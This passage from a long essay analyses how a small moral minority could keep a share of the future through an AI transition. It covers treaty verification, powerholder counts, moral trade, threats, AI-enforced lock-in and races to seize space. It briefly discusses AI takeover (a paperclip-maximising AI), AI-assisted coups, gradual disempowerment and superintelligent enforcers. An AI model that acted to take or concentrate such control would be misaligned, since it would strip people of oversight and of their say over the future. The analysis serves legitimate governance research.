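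There are partial precedents. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. The Soviet Union and the United States used satellites and inspections to check each other's compliance with limits on nuclear weapons. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, so each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from a breach. These agreements covered weapons that took years to build, which gave both countries time to notice cheating.

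An abrupt transition would take away most of that time. Suppose one side secretly grows twice as fast as agreed, and the other needs a month to find out. If the agreed pace is one doubling a year, the cheater will be about 6% ahead by then. At one doubling a week, it will be about 20 times its rival's size, and the rival may no longer be able to respond.

Forethought, along with Patell and Guest, also discusses AI systems that would automatically punish a breach, assets a state would forfeit by breaking its word, a joint military force under AI control, and a merger of the rival AI projects.

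Faster inspections might make matched growth possible even at high speed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips with built-in devices that can prove the chips' owners are following agreed rules. If inspectors thoroughly tested one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered ones. Proving that a government had no secret data centre would be much harder. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so two powers that wanted to rely on it in an abrupt transition would have to start well beforehand.

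## Models of representation: how a minority view gets a share

A treaty that divides the future among great powers may give the 1% group nothing, since the group isn't a party to it. What the group gets then depends on how many of the people who end up with power share its aims, and on whether the others could gain by trading with them.

### Drawing powerholders at random

Suppose that chance alone decides who ends up with power, that 1% of the candidates hold the group's view, and that each powerholder controls an equal part of future resources. With N powerholders, the chance that at least one of them holds the view is

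1 − 0.99^N

| Powerholders | Chance that at least one holds the view | Average share | Average share if at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 1% |

The average share is 1% in every case. Adding powerholders turns a small chance of getting everything into a near-certainty of getting a little.

Some groups should care about this a great deal. A group that only wants one galaxy kept as a nature reserve needs a tiny share, so with a thousand powerholders its chance of success rises from 1% to almost 100%. The 1% group, which values resources linearly, should be indifferent between a guaranteed 1% and a 1% chance of everything. A few groups should even prefer the gamble. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with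 the square of its size. For that person, a 1% chance of all the matter in reach is worth 100 times as much as a guaranteed 1% of it.

This point applies to an argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, that if only a few people have power, probably none of them will hold the correct moral view. A reader of their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), replied that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually large fraction of people who hold it. Concentrating power is therefore bad on average only if their having 10% of it is less than ten times as good as their having 1%. MacAskill agreed and said that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had meant to make. They think the condition holds because people with a small share can trade. So the 1% group should prefer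 many powerholders after all, if trade would make a small share more valuable.

The number of powerholders can differ from the number of powers. If five states survive the AI transition and one person rules each, the chance that any ruler holds the group's view is 4.9%. In a unipolar outcome where 10,000 citizens of a single country each controlled part of the resources, some of them would almost certainly hold that view.

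Real selection isn't random either. Ten people who seize power together probably know one another and think alike, so they may represent hardly more views than one person would. A minority view could also be rarer among the people likely to gain power than among everyone else. If only 1 in 10,000 of those people held it, there would be a 9.5% chance that at least one of a thousand powerholders chosen at random from them did.

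### Trading with people who disagree

Moral trade is an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better by its own moral view. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Victoria agrees to donate 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

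Even direct opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel, so they instead send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both think is a good charity.

Small parties already trade like this in parliaments. When a single-issue party holds the balance of power, it can vote for several government bills in return for the one policy it cares about most. The 1% group could do the same if its votes were decisive.

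The main obstacle is trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, and Ord suggests that such partners could put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. It is harder to know what someone would have done without the deal. A powerholder with no plans for a distant galaxy might claim he was about to fill it with statues of himself, so that the 1% group would pay him not to. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts reliable and negotiation easy, which would help prevent cheating but wouldn't obviously prevent false claims about what someone had planned.

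Tomasik imagines two ideologies competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from fighting. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that each side might value this compromise at about 60. Both would then prefer it to fighting, because each gives up what it minds losing least.

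Power still determines the terms, as it does in deals between great powers. Tomasik therefore warns small movements that expect to grow against settling too early for too little, though waiting can also go wrong. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. A gradual transition lets a growing movement choose when to settle, while in an abrupt one it has to bargain with whatever strength it has at the time.

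The most promising trades are between people who want different resources. If most people would be content with a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, they could have it while the 1% group took the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wishes never run out as in the whole population. On that guess, an altruistic view with 1% support overall might have 10% support among the people who still want distant galaxies, and so get about a tenth of those galaxies.

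That depends on other people's wishes running out, and wealth may give them new ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might collect galaxies like stamps, and note that billionaires give only a slightly larger share of their money to charity than the middle class does. They also think the timing of the bargain matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a guarantee of those comforts. Once they have the comforts anyway, more galaxies may be the only thing left to want. A gradual transition could therefore give the 1% group many chances to trade, with the best terms at the beginning.

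Trade achieves much less if both sides always want more. Two people who each own a galaxy, one devoted to pleasure and the other to freedom, might both create societies that are blissful and free, but even if each society were almost perfect by both standards, neither owner would get more than twice what they would have had alone. Groups with similar aims may be especially poor trading partners. People who want to fill the same galaxies with slightly different kinds of happy minds can offer each other much less than either group could get from someone who only cares about Earth's forests.

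### Paying for what everybody wants a little

When people share a minor wish, it can attract far more resources than any of them would spend on it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values a little. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same quantity of flourishing civilisations.

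If each owner decides alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousandfold gain. The civilisations are a moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it.

The deal works only if there are enough owners. A thousand owners would break even, but with a hundred, each would lose nine tenths of the value of their galaxy. So if an abrupt transition left a hundred people in charge, they might never fund something that a million people would have agreed to fund.

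Having many owners doesn't guarantee that they will provide a shared good, because each would like the others to contribute while keeping their own galaxy for simulations. Governments now solve this problem with taxes. Forethought hoped that superintelligent AI would let people solve it by voluntary contract, but found this surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to contribute. A million owners with no common government could therefore do worse than a million voters who can tax one another.

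This could help the 1% group a great deal if other people care even slightly about happy lives. If they don't, the group may pay taxes towards goods it considers worthless. People might also prefer a smaller coalition. Suppose ten billion people value flourishing civilisations at 0.0001 a unit, and a billion of them value the glory of their own nation at 0.01. Working with their compatriots gets the nationalists 10 million units of value for every unit each contributes, while working with everyone gets them only 1 million.

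The case for spreading power also depends on how people divide resources between themselves and shared goods. If each person wants 10 units for themselves before spending anything on a shared good, a single ruler with 1,000 units keeps 10 and spends 990 on it. A hundred owners with 10 units each may spend nothing on it, even if they can coordinate, because they value it too little to give up anything of their own. But if people always devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared goods, as many donors now seem to do, neither the number of owners nor their ability to coordinate affects the total spent.

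### How many powerholders would be enough?

Forethought combined several of these effects in *The value of moral diversity*, which asks how many powerholders would be best for the future. Its main model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, "rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" are satisfied with what they can get nearby. Space goes to auction. The easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours, which leaves everything further out cheap for the others. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, equally rich on average, the fraction of the possible value that the world achieves is

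B ÷ (R + B)

Forethought measures value by the moral view that its author would endorse after reflection, but any group can put itself in the place of the bodhisattvas. If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the average result with N powerholders is

p ÷ (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

The first part is the share of the distant resources that the bodhisattvas get once somebody wants those resources. The second part is the chance that anybody with power wants them.

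| Powerholders | View held by 1 in 10,000, rivals equally rare | View held by 1%, rivals also 1% | View held by 1%, rivals 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 43% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |

In each column, the benefit grows with the number of powerholders until somebody is almost certain to want the distant resources, and then it levels off. For the 1% group, a few hundred powerholders would be enough. Beyond that, the group's share depends only on how many rivals it has. If half of all people were rivals, it would get about 2%. Forethought likewise finds that a few highly motivated people add little if more than 10% of powerholders are rivals, and hopes that moral public goods would help in that case.

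Forethought doesn't know how common bodhisattvas are, and its rough estimate runs from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. It multiplies the chance that someone is strongly committed to doing good (0.1% to 50%), the chance that such a person reflects in the right way (10% to 50%) and the chance that they start from the right intuitions (1% to 100%). When Forethought averages over the range of estimates, and assumes that rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same benefit until there are between 100,000 and a million of them.

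Its estimate for moral public goods also levels off at about a million powerholders. Powerholders may also improve one another's thinking, whereas a lone dictator might be surrounded by flatterers. Most of that benefit comes with the first ten to a hundred people, although it might take up to 10,000 powerholders for one of them to champion a rare view with an important insight.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would make the future worthless, perhaps by triggering a physical process that wrecks the universe. If one person in 100,000 were a destroyer, a group of 10,000 powerholders would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of a million would almost certainly include one. Forethought's wild guess is that destroyers make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people, in which case about 10,000 powerholders would be best. It doubts that one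 person could do so much damage, because the others would probably see the danger and demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system.

Forethought suggests that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, though it says the true figure is probably higher. Its models leave out fairness and the kind of people who tend to seize power. It also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, which is least realistic for small groups. The main input ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million, so the exact answer deserves little weight.

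The curve's overall shape is more believable than its exact numbers. Rare views gain a great deal when the number of powerholders rises from one to several thousand, but hardly anything when it rises from ten million to a billion. Forethought concludes that AI-assisted coups by small groups are a worse danger than a gradual rise in inequality. An abrupt transition therefore harms minority views mainly if it leaves very few people in charge.

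### Threats, bans and extortion

The same deals that let a minority buy what it wants also let others threaten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he pays, she spends them on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer, so either outcome is worse for him than if Alice had never existed.

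The 1% group would be an obvious target for threats, because anyone who could create miserable lives with few resources could threaten the group with doing so. The group might also be less willing than others to make such threats itself. If people carried out even a few, the damage could be enormous. Suppose 99% of the world's resources go to happy lives and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent on happy lives does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh the good.

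A single ruler with no rivals faces no such extortion, so this is a real argument against having many independent powerholders, though its strength is unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little public research exists because discussing the subject might make threats more likely. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

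Majorities can also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised, though a person who cares only about pleasure might consider them among the best things money can buy. Having a thousand powerholders protects the 1% group only if each powerholder can decide how to use their own part of the resources.

MacAskill still thinks trade and partial moral agreement are a reason for hope, at least setting aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. He calls that a big caveat, and it matters here because threats could lead to such suffering. He now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

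### Views that nobody in power holds

Trade helps people who have something to trade. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a multipolar outcome would much help a value system with no share of power. If an AI that only wanted paperclips took over the universe, people would consider the result worthless. The result would be no better if several AIs divided the universe and one made paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks.

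Many people feel that a balance of power would help anyway, and Carlsmith looked for reasons why it might. Rivals could stop one another from pursuing any aim to its extreme, or their interactions could produce something healthier than a set of separate empires. He thought both ideas were worth exploring but didn't find a convincing account of either. People may be assuming that having more powerholders makes it more likely that at least one shares their values. This is the selection argument again, and it fails if those values are too rare or too specific for any powerholder to share.

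His doubt is strongest if the powerholders' aims have nothing in common with the excluded group's. If the powerholders all care slightly about happy lives, a moral public good could still emerge even if the 1% group has no power. The group could also try to persuade the powerholders, but as Forethought points out, people without power may lack the AI they need to develop their case, and powerholders may not take them seriously.

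### A ruler who shares

Minorities might also get more from one ruler than from many rivals. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, argues that most people in secure control of an obedient superintelligent AI (ASI) would treat others well. Past rulers exploited their subjects because they needed labour and money, and feared that losing power would mean death. A ruler with such an AI would have neither that need nor that fear, could make everyone richer than a king at almost no cost, and would have honest advice for centuries. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He expects several rivals with comparable AI to be more dangerous, because competition would push them towards drastic action.

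These figures are guesses about a situation nobody has been in. A critic in the discussion of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few?* thought that extreme comfort was more likely to make a ruler complacent than wise, like a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never faces difficulty. An AI could also steer its owner towards almost any ideology. Herd replied that rulers wouldn't need to become wiser, as long as they cared about others' happiness slightly more than they enjoyed others' suffering. He conceded that malevolent people are more common in positions of power than elsewhere, and that relying on a ruler's goodwill would not be safe.

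Even Herd's good outcome might not give the 1% group what it wants. He says that a ruler would have no need to mistreat people, but he sets aside whether refusing them equal shares of the galaxies would count as mistreatment. The group's members could live in luxury while the ruler left distant space empty or used it for a hobby.

For a modest request, though, a generous ruler could make a large difference. The group that wants one galaxy as a nature reserve has a 1% chance that a randomly chosen ruler shares its view. If one in five of the other possible rulers would grant the request, the group's chance of getting the reserve rises to about 21%. It could also keep asking for as long as the ruler would listen, but it would have nothing to offer in return.

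## Arguments about permanence: whether a gradual transition leaves later chances

A gradual transition gives the 1% group later chances only if shares can still change after the transition ends. Until now they always could, because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and inventions or foreign armies upset the arrangements they had left. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but eventually settles in one slot.

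### How shares could become fixed

MacAskill's most detailed argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose a government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI whose only goal is to enforce that constitution, and builds every police and military robot to obey it. It stores copies of the AI in several places so no single disaster can destroy them all. Because AIs may change as they learn, the government sometimes reloads the original and has it check whether the current enforcers still have the right goal. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

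One country could do this at home without a world government, and the result would last as long as the country kept its share of world power. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's police and military AIs would uphold it.

People could also stay in power much longer. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who did not want to live on could design successors who shared his views and a population that liked being ruled by them. He would then have little need for secret police.

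Designing the values of successors could keep minority views from spreading, even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If morality advances in the same way, a view that 1% of people hold today might become common over several generations. It probably won't if most parents (or the companies that make digital minds) choose what the next generation will value. Adults might also alter their own minds so that no argument could change their religion or politics, perhaps because their neighbours press them to prove their loyalty.

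| Mechanism | What it fixes | Does it need a single ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions run by AI | Laws and treaties | No, but a treaty needs inspections |
| Very long lives | Who holds power | No |
| Designed successors | What later generations want | No |
| Self-modification | What living people want | No |
| End of technological surprise | Which methods and weapons work best | No |
| Worldwide concentration of power | Freedom from outside rivals | Yes, or a single coalition |
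| Defence-dominance | Who owns which territory | No |

Only one of these seven mechanisms needs a single ruler, so a multipolar outcome doesn't by itself preserve later chances to change course. But long lives and designed successors only let rulers fix what happens within their own borders, and a rival that can conquer them can undo most of it. Permanence among several powers therefore depends heavily on how easy it is to hold territory.

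Shares of the future can also keep changing after values stop changing. Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as the point after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than seemed possible before, and is very unlikely to adopt any others. Five powers could still trade and fight over territory for a million years after that point. If none of them would ever care about happy lives, the 1% group would gain nothing from these changes unless it still had something to trade.

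### From ten years to for ever

A ruler could turn temporary control into permanent control. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime's chance of lasting indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If a regime had a 10% chance of falling in every decade, it would have a 35% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk were instead 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and kept halving as the periods doubled, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

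A gradual transition gives minorities more years to bargain and would-be rulers more years to complete these early steps. The point of no return could come well before anyone can build an AI that enforces a constitution, and it might look like an ordinary extension of emergency powers.

There is plenty of evidence that people would try to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill also thinks the American founders may turn out to have succeeded. Their values have lasted about 250 years, and would last much longer if the United States built the first superintelligence and had it enforce institutions based on them.

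### Why stars might never change hands

Defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it, has never lasted on Earth. Castles and trenches gave defenders the advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. But if inventors eventually make all the important discoveries, and defenders have the advantage at that point, they may keep it permanently.

Distance is the main reason to expect defenders to have the advantage between stars. Suppose an attacker is 100 light years from its target. It sees the target as it was 100 years ago, and its fastest weapons take at least another 100 years to arrive, so the defender has at least 200 years to prepare after the moment the attacker sees. The attacker then waits another century to learn whether the strike worked. Meanwhile, the defender can scatter dust to absorb the first beams or missiles, move its equipment, and repair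 damage with energy from its own star. One guess is that an attacker would have to use five times as many resources as the defender, and possibly twenty times as many.

The advantage would take time to develop. Settlers who reached a star a few years before their rivals would have few defences and might need about twenty years to build a basic power supply, so arriving first may not be enough to own the star. Some weapons might also destroy a region without conquering it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites an estimate of about 25% that a very advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A civilisation would gain no resources by triggering it, but could threaten to do so.

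If defenders do have the advantage, the first division of the stars matters a great deal, because owners can keep their stars until they choose to give or trade them away. Suppose the 1% group has 0.2% of the world's wealth and no rockets. If every person gets an equal claim, the group gets 1% of the stars. If governments hold an auction, it gets about 0.2%, or more if few other people bid. If anyone can keep whatever they reach first, it gets nothing. People might choose among these rules in a few weeks of negotiation, and the effects of that choice could last for billions of years.

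Later trades could correct a bad start, but distance makes them difficult too. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy, and that Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. He might never find out, because computers running blissful minds might look just like computers running copies of Earl. The large gains that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from moral trade would therefore be easier to secure before the traders leave the solar system.

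MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts improving very rapidly. By his figures, sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach, at close to the speed of light, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. But one minute of that output would supply humanity at its present rate of use for about 40 million years. Anyone who wants to settle the universe quickly must therefore first collect far more sunlight than falls on the Earth.

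### Seizing the Sun's energy

One proposal about the governance of space holds that a single actor could win control of the long-term future at any of three stages: on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; in the solar system, by taking most of the Sun's energy; or in the galaxy, by reaching other stars first. Its rough guess is that about 70% of the outcome depends on the first stage, 30% on the second, and almost nothing on the third, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could reach the stars before anyone else and stop rivals from leaving. Without that energy, reaching even the nearest star would probably take about a century.

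The second stage would involve a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar panels in orbit around the Sun. Robots would mine asteroids to make panels, and the panels would power more mining. Under the proposal, construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. A thousandth of a full swarm would supply about 700 million times as much energy as Earth. If that figure refers to human energy use, it looks too low, because a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times what people now use.

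Most of the growth would come at the end. In a plan that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, robots collect material for 31 years and gather 99% of it in the last four. The total therefore grows a hundredfold in four years, which means that it doubles about every seven months. Suppose two powers make equal initial investments and both grow at this rate until they have used up everything there is to take. The leader's final share is

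1 ÷ (1 + 2^(−head start ÷ doubling time))

| Head start | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% |
| 1 year | 76% |
| 2 years | 91% |
| 4 years | 99% |

In the growth models, a follower could catch up once the leader reached its limits, because each country had its own limits. In the solar system, both sides share one Sun, so a temporary head start becomes a permanent difference in what each side owns. If both grew at a tenth of the speed, a one-year head start would give the leader only a 53% share. The share depends on how many times the leader's industry can double before the follower begins. That is determined by the speed of industrial growth rather than the speed of AI progress, so a gradual AI transition could still end in an abrupt division of the solar system.

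A project that started late could catch up by spending more. By the proposal's figures, a project that began with $500 million would grow to about 80 times its original size in four years, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to match it. Owning panels might not secure the sunlight, because a rival could shade them by placing its own panels closer to the Sun. That would start a race to place panels ever closer, up to the point where they overheated.

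Kokotajlo agreed that a one-year head start would be decisive but didn't expect anyone to get one. He argued that technology for building self-replicating industry in space would also work on Earth, and that everyone who had it would start growing as fast as they could. He compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The proposal's author answered that a weaker country might put all its resources into space while stronger ones were busy competing on Earth. Kokotajlo also thought the estimated construction times were too long, since a colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years.

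Davidson suspected that the second stage might not matter much, because Earth has room for so much growth that somebody could gain a decisive strategic advantage without leaving it. Another critic doubted the whole timetable, because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and the people working on parts of it have little money and no common project. Closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, and nobody could hide an effort that large. The author thought secrecy had only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long.

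These objections make a secret seizure of the Sun by a weak country or a mining company look unlikely, but they do much less to rule out a seizure by a power that already leads on Earth.

### Could the United States shut its rivals out?

A leader could lengthen its head start by stopping other countries from launching anything into space. Some 80 countries have operated satellites, but fewer than 15 can launch their own, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Chokepoints in Space Power*. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

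Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, distinguish two ways to use such a lead. In a soft lock-out, the leader occupies the best orbits and lunar sites. They estimate this would add $49 billion to $73 billion (5% to 7%) to a rival's costs on a project of about $1 trillion, far too little to keep a determined rival out.

In a hard lock-out, the leader puts interceptors in orbit and shoots down other countries' rockets as they take off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system large enough for today's launch sites would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford this. Its planned Golden Dome missile defence would have similar abilities and is estimated to cost about $1.2 trillion over the same period.

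Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* notes that the planned constellation does not yet exist, although the US Air Force set up its first programme for such interceptors in 1961, as FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) recounts. Stone and colleagues report that it would be ineffective for a leader to fill orbits with wreckage instead, a danger that Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* examined.

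Rivals could try to break the leader's blockade by launching many rockets at once, destroying the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. The leader would also have to maintain the blockade until its own space industry could outproduce everyone else's. Stone and colleagues put the chance that a lock-out leads to a decisive strategic advantage at about 5%. They think it about 85% likely that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that a well-funded follower could still overcome, and about 10% likely that the balance of power in space reflects the one on Earth. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut rivals out but to hold back from using them.

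Even a 5% chance gives rivals a reason to negotiate early. CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?* urges the United States to talk to China and Russia about space-based interceptors before either develops a military or political response. Meanwhile, companies may establish claims of their own. In a 2026 post from the Bennett School at Cambridge, Terzi and Marcuzzi warn that private claims on the Moon could soon look more like acts of government than business decisions. The 1% group has no part in the talks between governments or in the companies' decisions, but it could ask for rules on how countries and companies acquire resources in space while they would still give up little by agreeing.

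### When nothing becomes fixed

A minority has reason to fear not only that shares stop changing too early, the danger discussed so far, but also that they never stop. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. An agreement that leaves every power somewhat dissatisfied doesn't count, because the powers chose it.

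His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one decided that this should happen or could have stopped it.

Digital minds could go through something similar much faster, since their owners could copy the most productive ones and adjust them to work harder. Bostrom suggested that, in an extreme case, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Settlers in space who used resources for anything except further settlement might also lose out to those who didn't. These settlers would include the 1% group, which wants resources to create happy lives.

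Suppose everyone else's resources grow by 3% a year, while the group's grow by only 2% because it spends more of its income on happy lives. Its share of all resources falls from 1% to 0.38% in a century and to about 0.05% in three centuries. At growth rates of 30% and 20%, the fall to 0.05% takes less than forty years. The group would get richer throughout, and its share would shrink with no single decisive loss.

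Assadi admits that competition looks weak at present. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and they would probably be richer if they relaxed the rules. But he argues that this weakness may not last, because people now live far above subsistence, which they may not always do, and because technology now changes too quickly for competition to select the practices best suited to it. If he is right, rapid change protects odd and wasteful values for a while, and competitive pressure on them returns when progress slows.

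Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without any of these. If so, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Someone who is 80% sure of a world government, 80% sure of strong cooperation if there is no such government, and 80% sure of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither should still put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.8% or more (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). At 50% for each, the minimum is 12.5%. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure.

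Defence-dominance thus protects a small share and makes the first division permanent for the same reason. It doesn't prevent a race for what nobody owns yet. Suppose two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty one, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first ends up with

0.5 − a + a ÷ (a + b)

Each power does best by using up 0.25, half of what it had. They divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, but they could have had 1 each by agreeing not to race. If ten powers did the same, each would use up 90% of its original holding. Forethought worries that such a race would favour "locust" value systems, whose only goal is to acquire and consume resources, though it is unclear how much energy settlers could waste in this way.

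Its proposed remedy, taken from a supplement to the scenario *AI 2040*, is to put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. The nightwatchman would stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others, causing enormous suffering or destroying the universe, and would let no craft leave without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts, which would solve Earl's problem. This would protect small owners very well, but Forethought acknowledges that it is a lock-in. An error in the design could affect every settled star at once, and the group would need to get its share into the rules before the first craft left.

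People might lose influence on Earth in much the same gradual way. Governments have listened to ordinary citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and feared revolts. If AI takes over the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken one by one, even if nobody seizes power and elections take place on time. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this danger gradual disempowerment. It is a particular problem for the simple argument about speed, because by year fifteen of a gradual transition the 1% group's labour may be worthless and its votes may matter less.

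### Would early effects wash out?

Many people doubt that anything we do now could have predictable effects in the very distant future. Hardly any victory or treaty in history has lasted. If this continues, the 1% group will always have another chance to win a share of the future, but no share it wins will last.

MacAskill answers that past change had causes, such as death, disobedient heirs and new inventions, and that each of these could end. This seems right, since records of how long regimes last all come from a world in which rulers died, and so are weak evidence about a world in which they don't. But he shows only that change could stop. For it to stop, somebody must also want that, and must design a system that works as intended for far longer than anybody can test it.

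He also thinks sceptics are wrong to treat human extinction as the one event whose effects would certainly last. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and that if none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On those figures, preventing extinction mostly changes who uses the resources, and is worth perhaps a quarter of what it first seemed if every civilisation is equally good. Anyone who thinks it matters more than that must believe that some civilisations will remain better than others for a very long time. A sceptic could accept all this and care less about extinction, so the case against the sceptics depends mostly on the argument about the causes of change.

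MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That could mean a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed, or a near-certainty that some things do. The 1% group would want to prepare differently for each possibility.

### Thirty years and five powers

Suppose the AI transition takes thirty years and leaves five independent powers. If they can still amend their treaties, if people still change their minds, and if nobody has claimed much of space, the 1% group could fail throughout the transition and still succeed thirty years after it ends.

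The same thirty years could instead lead up to a single allocation in year thirty-five, when the five powers agree on who gets which stars and defence-dominance makes the agreement last. Everything the group won before then concerned resources on Earth, a tiny fraction of the total. It gets one real chance at the rest, after the transition, when its members may have little left to offer. A group that had saved its influence for that negotiation would do better than one that had used it to win yearly concessions.

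If the five can't agree on anything, the group may keep legal ownership of what it has while its share of all resources shrinks, because faster-growing rivals take what nobody owned. A guarantee of 1% of present resources wouldn't help much. The group would need a guarantee of 1% of whatever anyone acquires later, and some way to collect it.

The case for settling early also applies to space, and the group should ask for its share before anyone knows which power will reach it first.

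## Measurements and forecasts: how fast AI is moving and how far the leader is ahead

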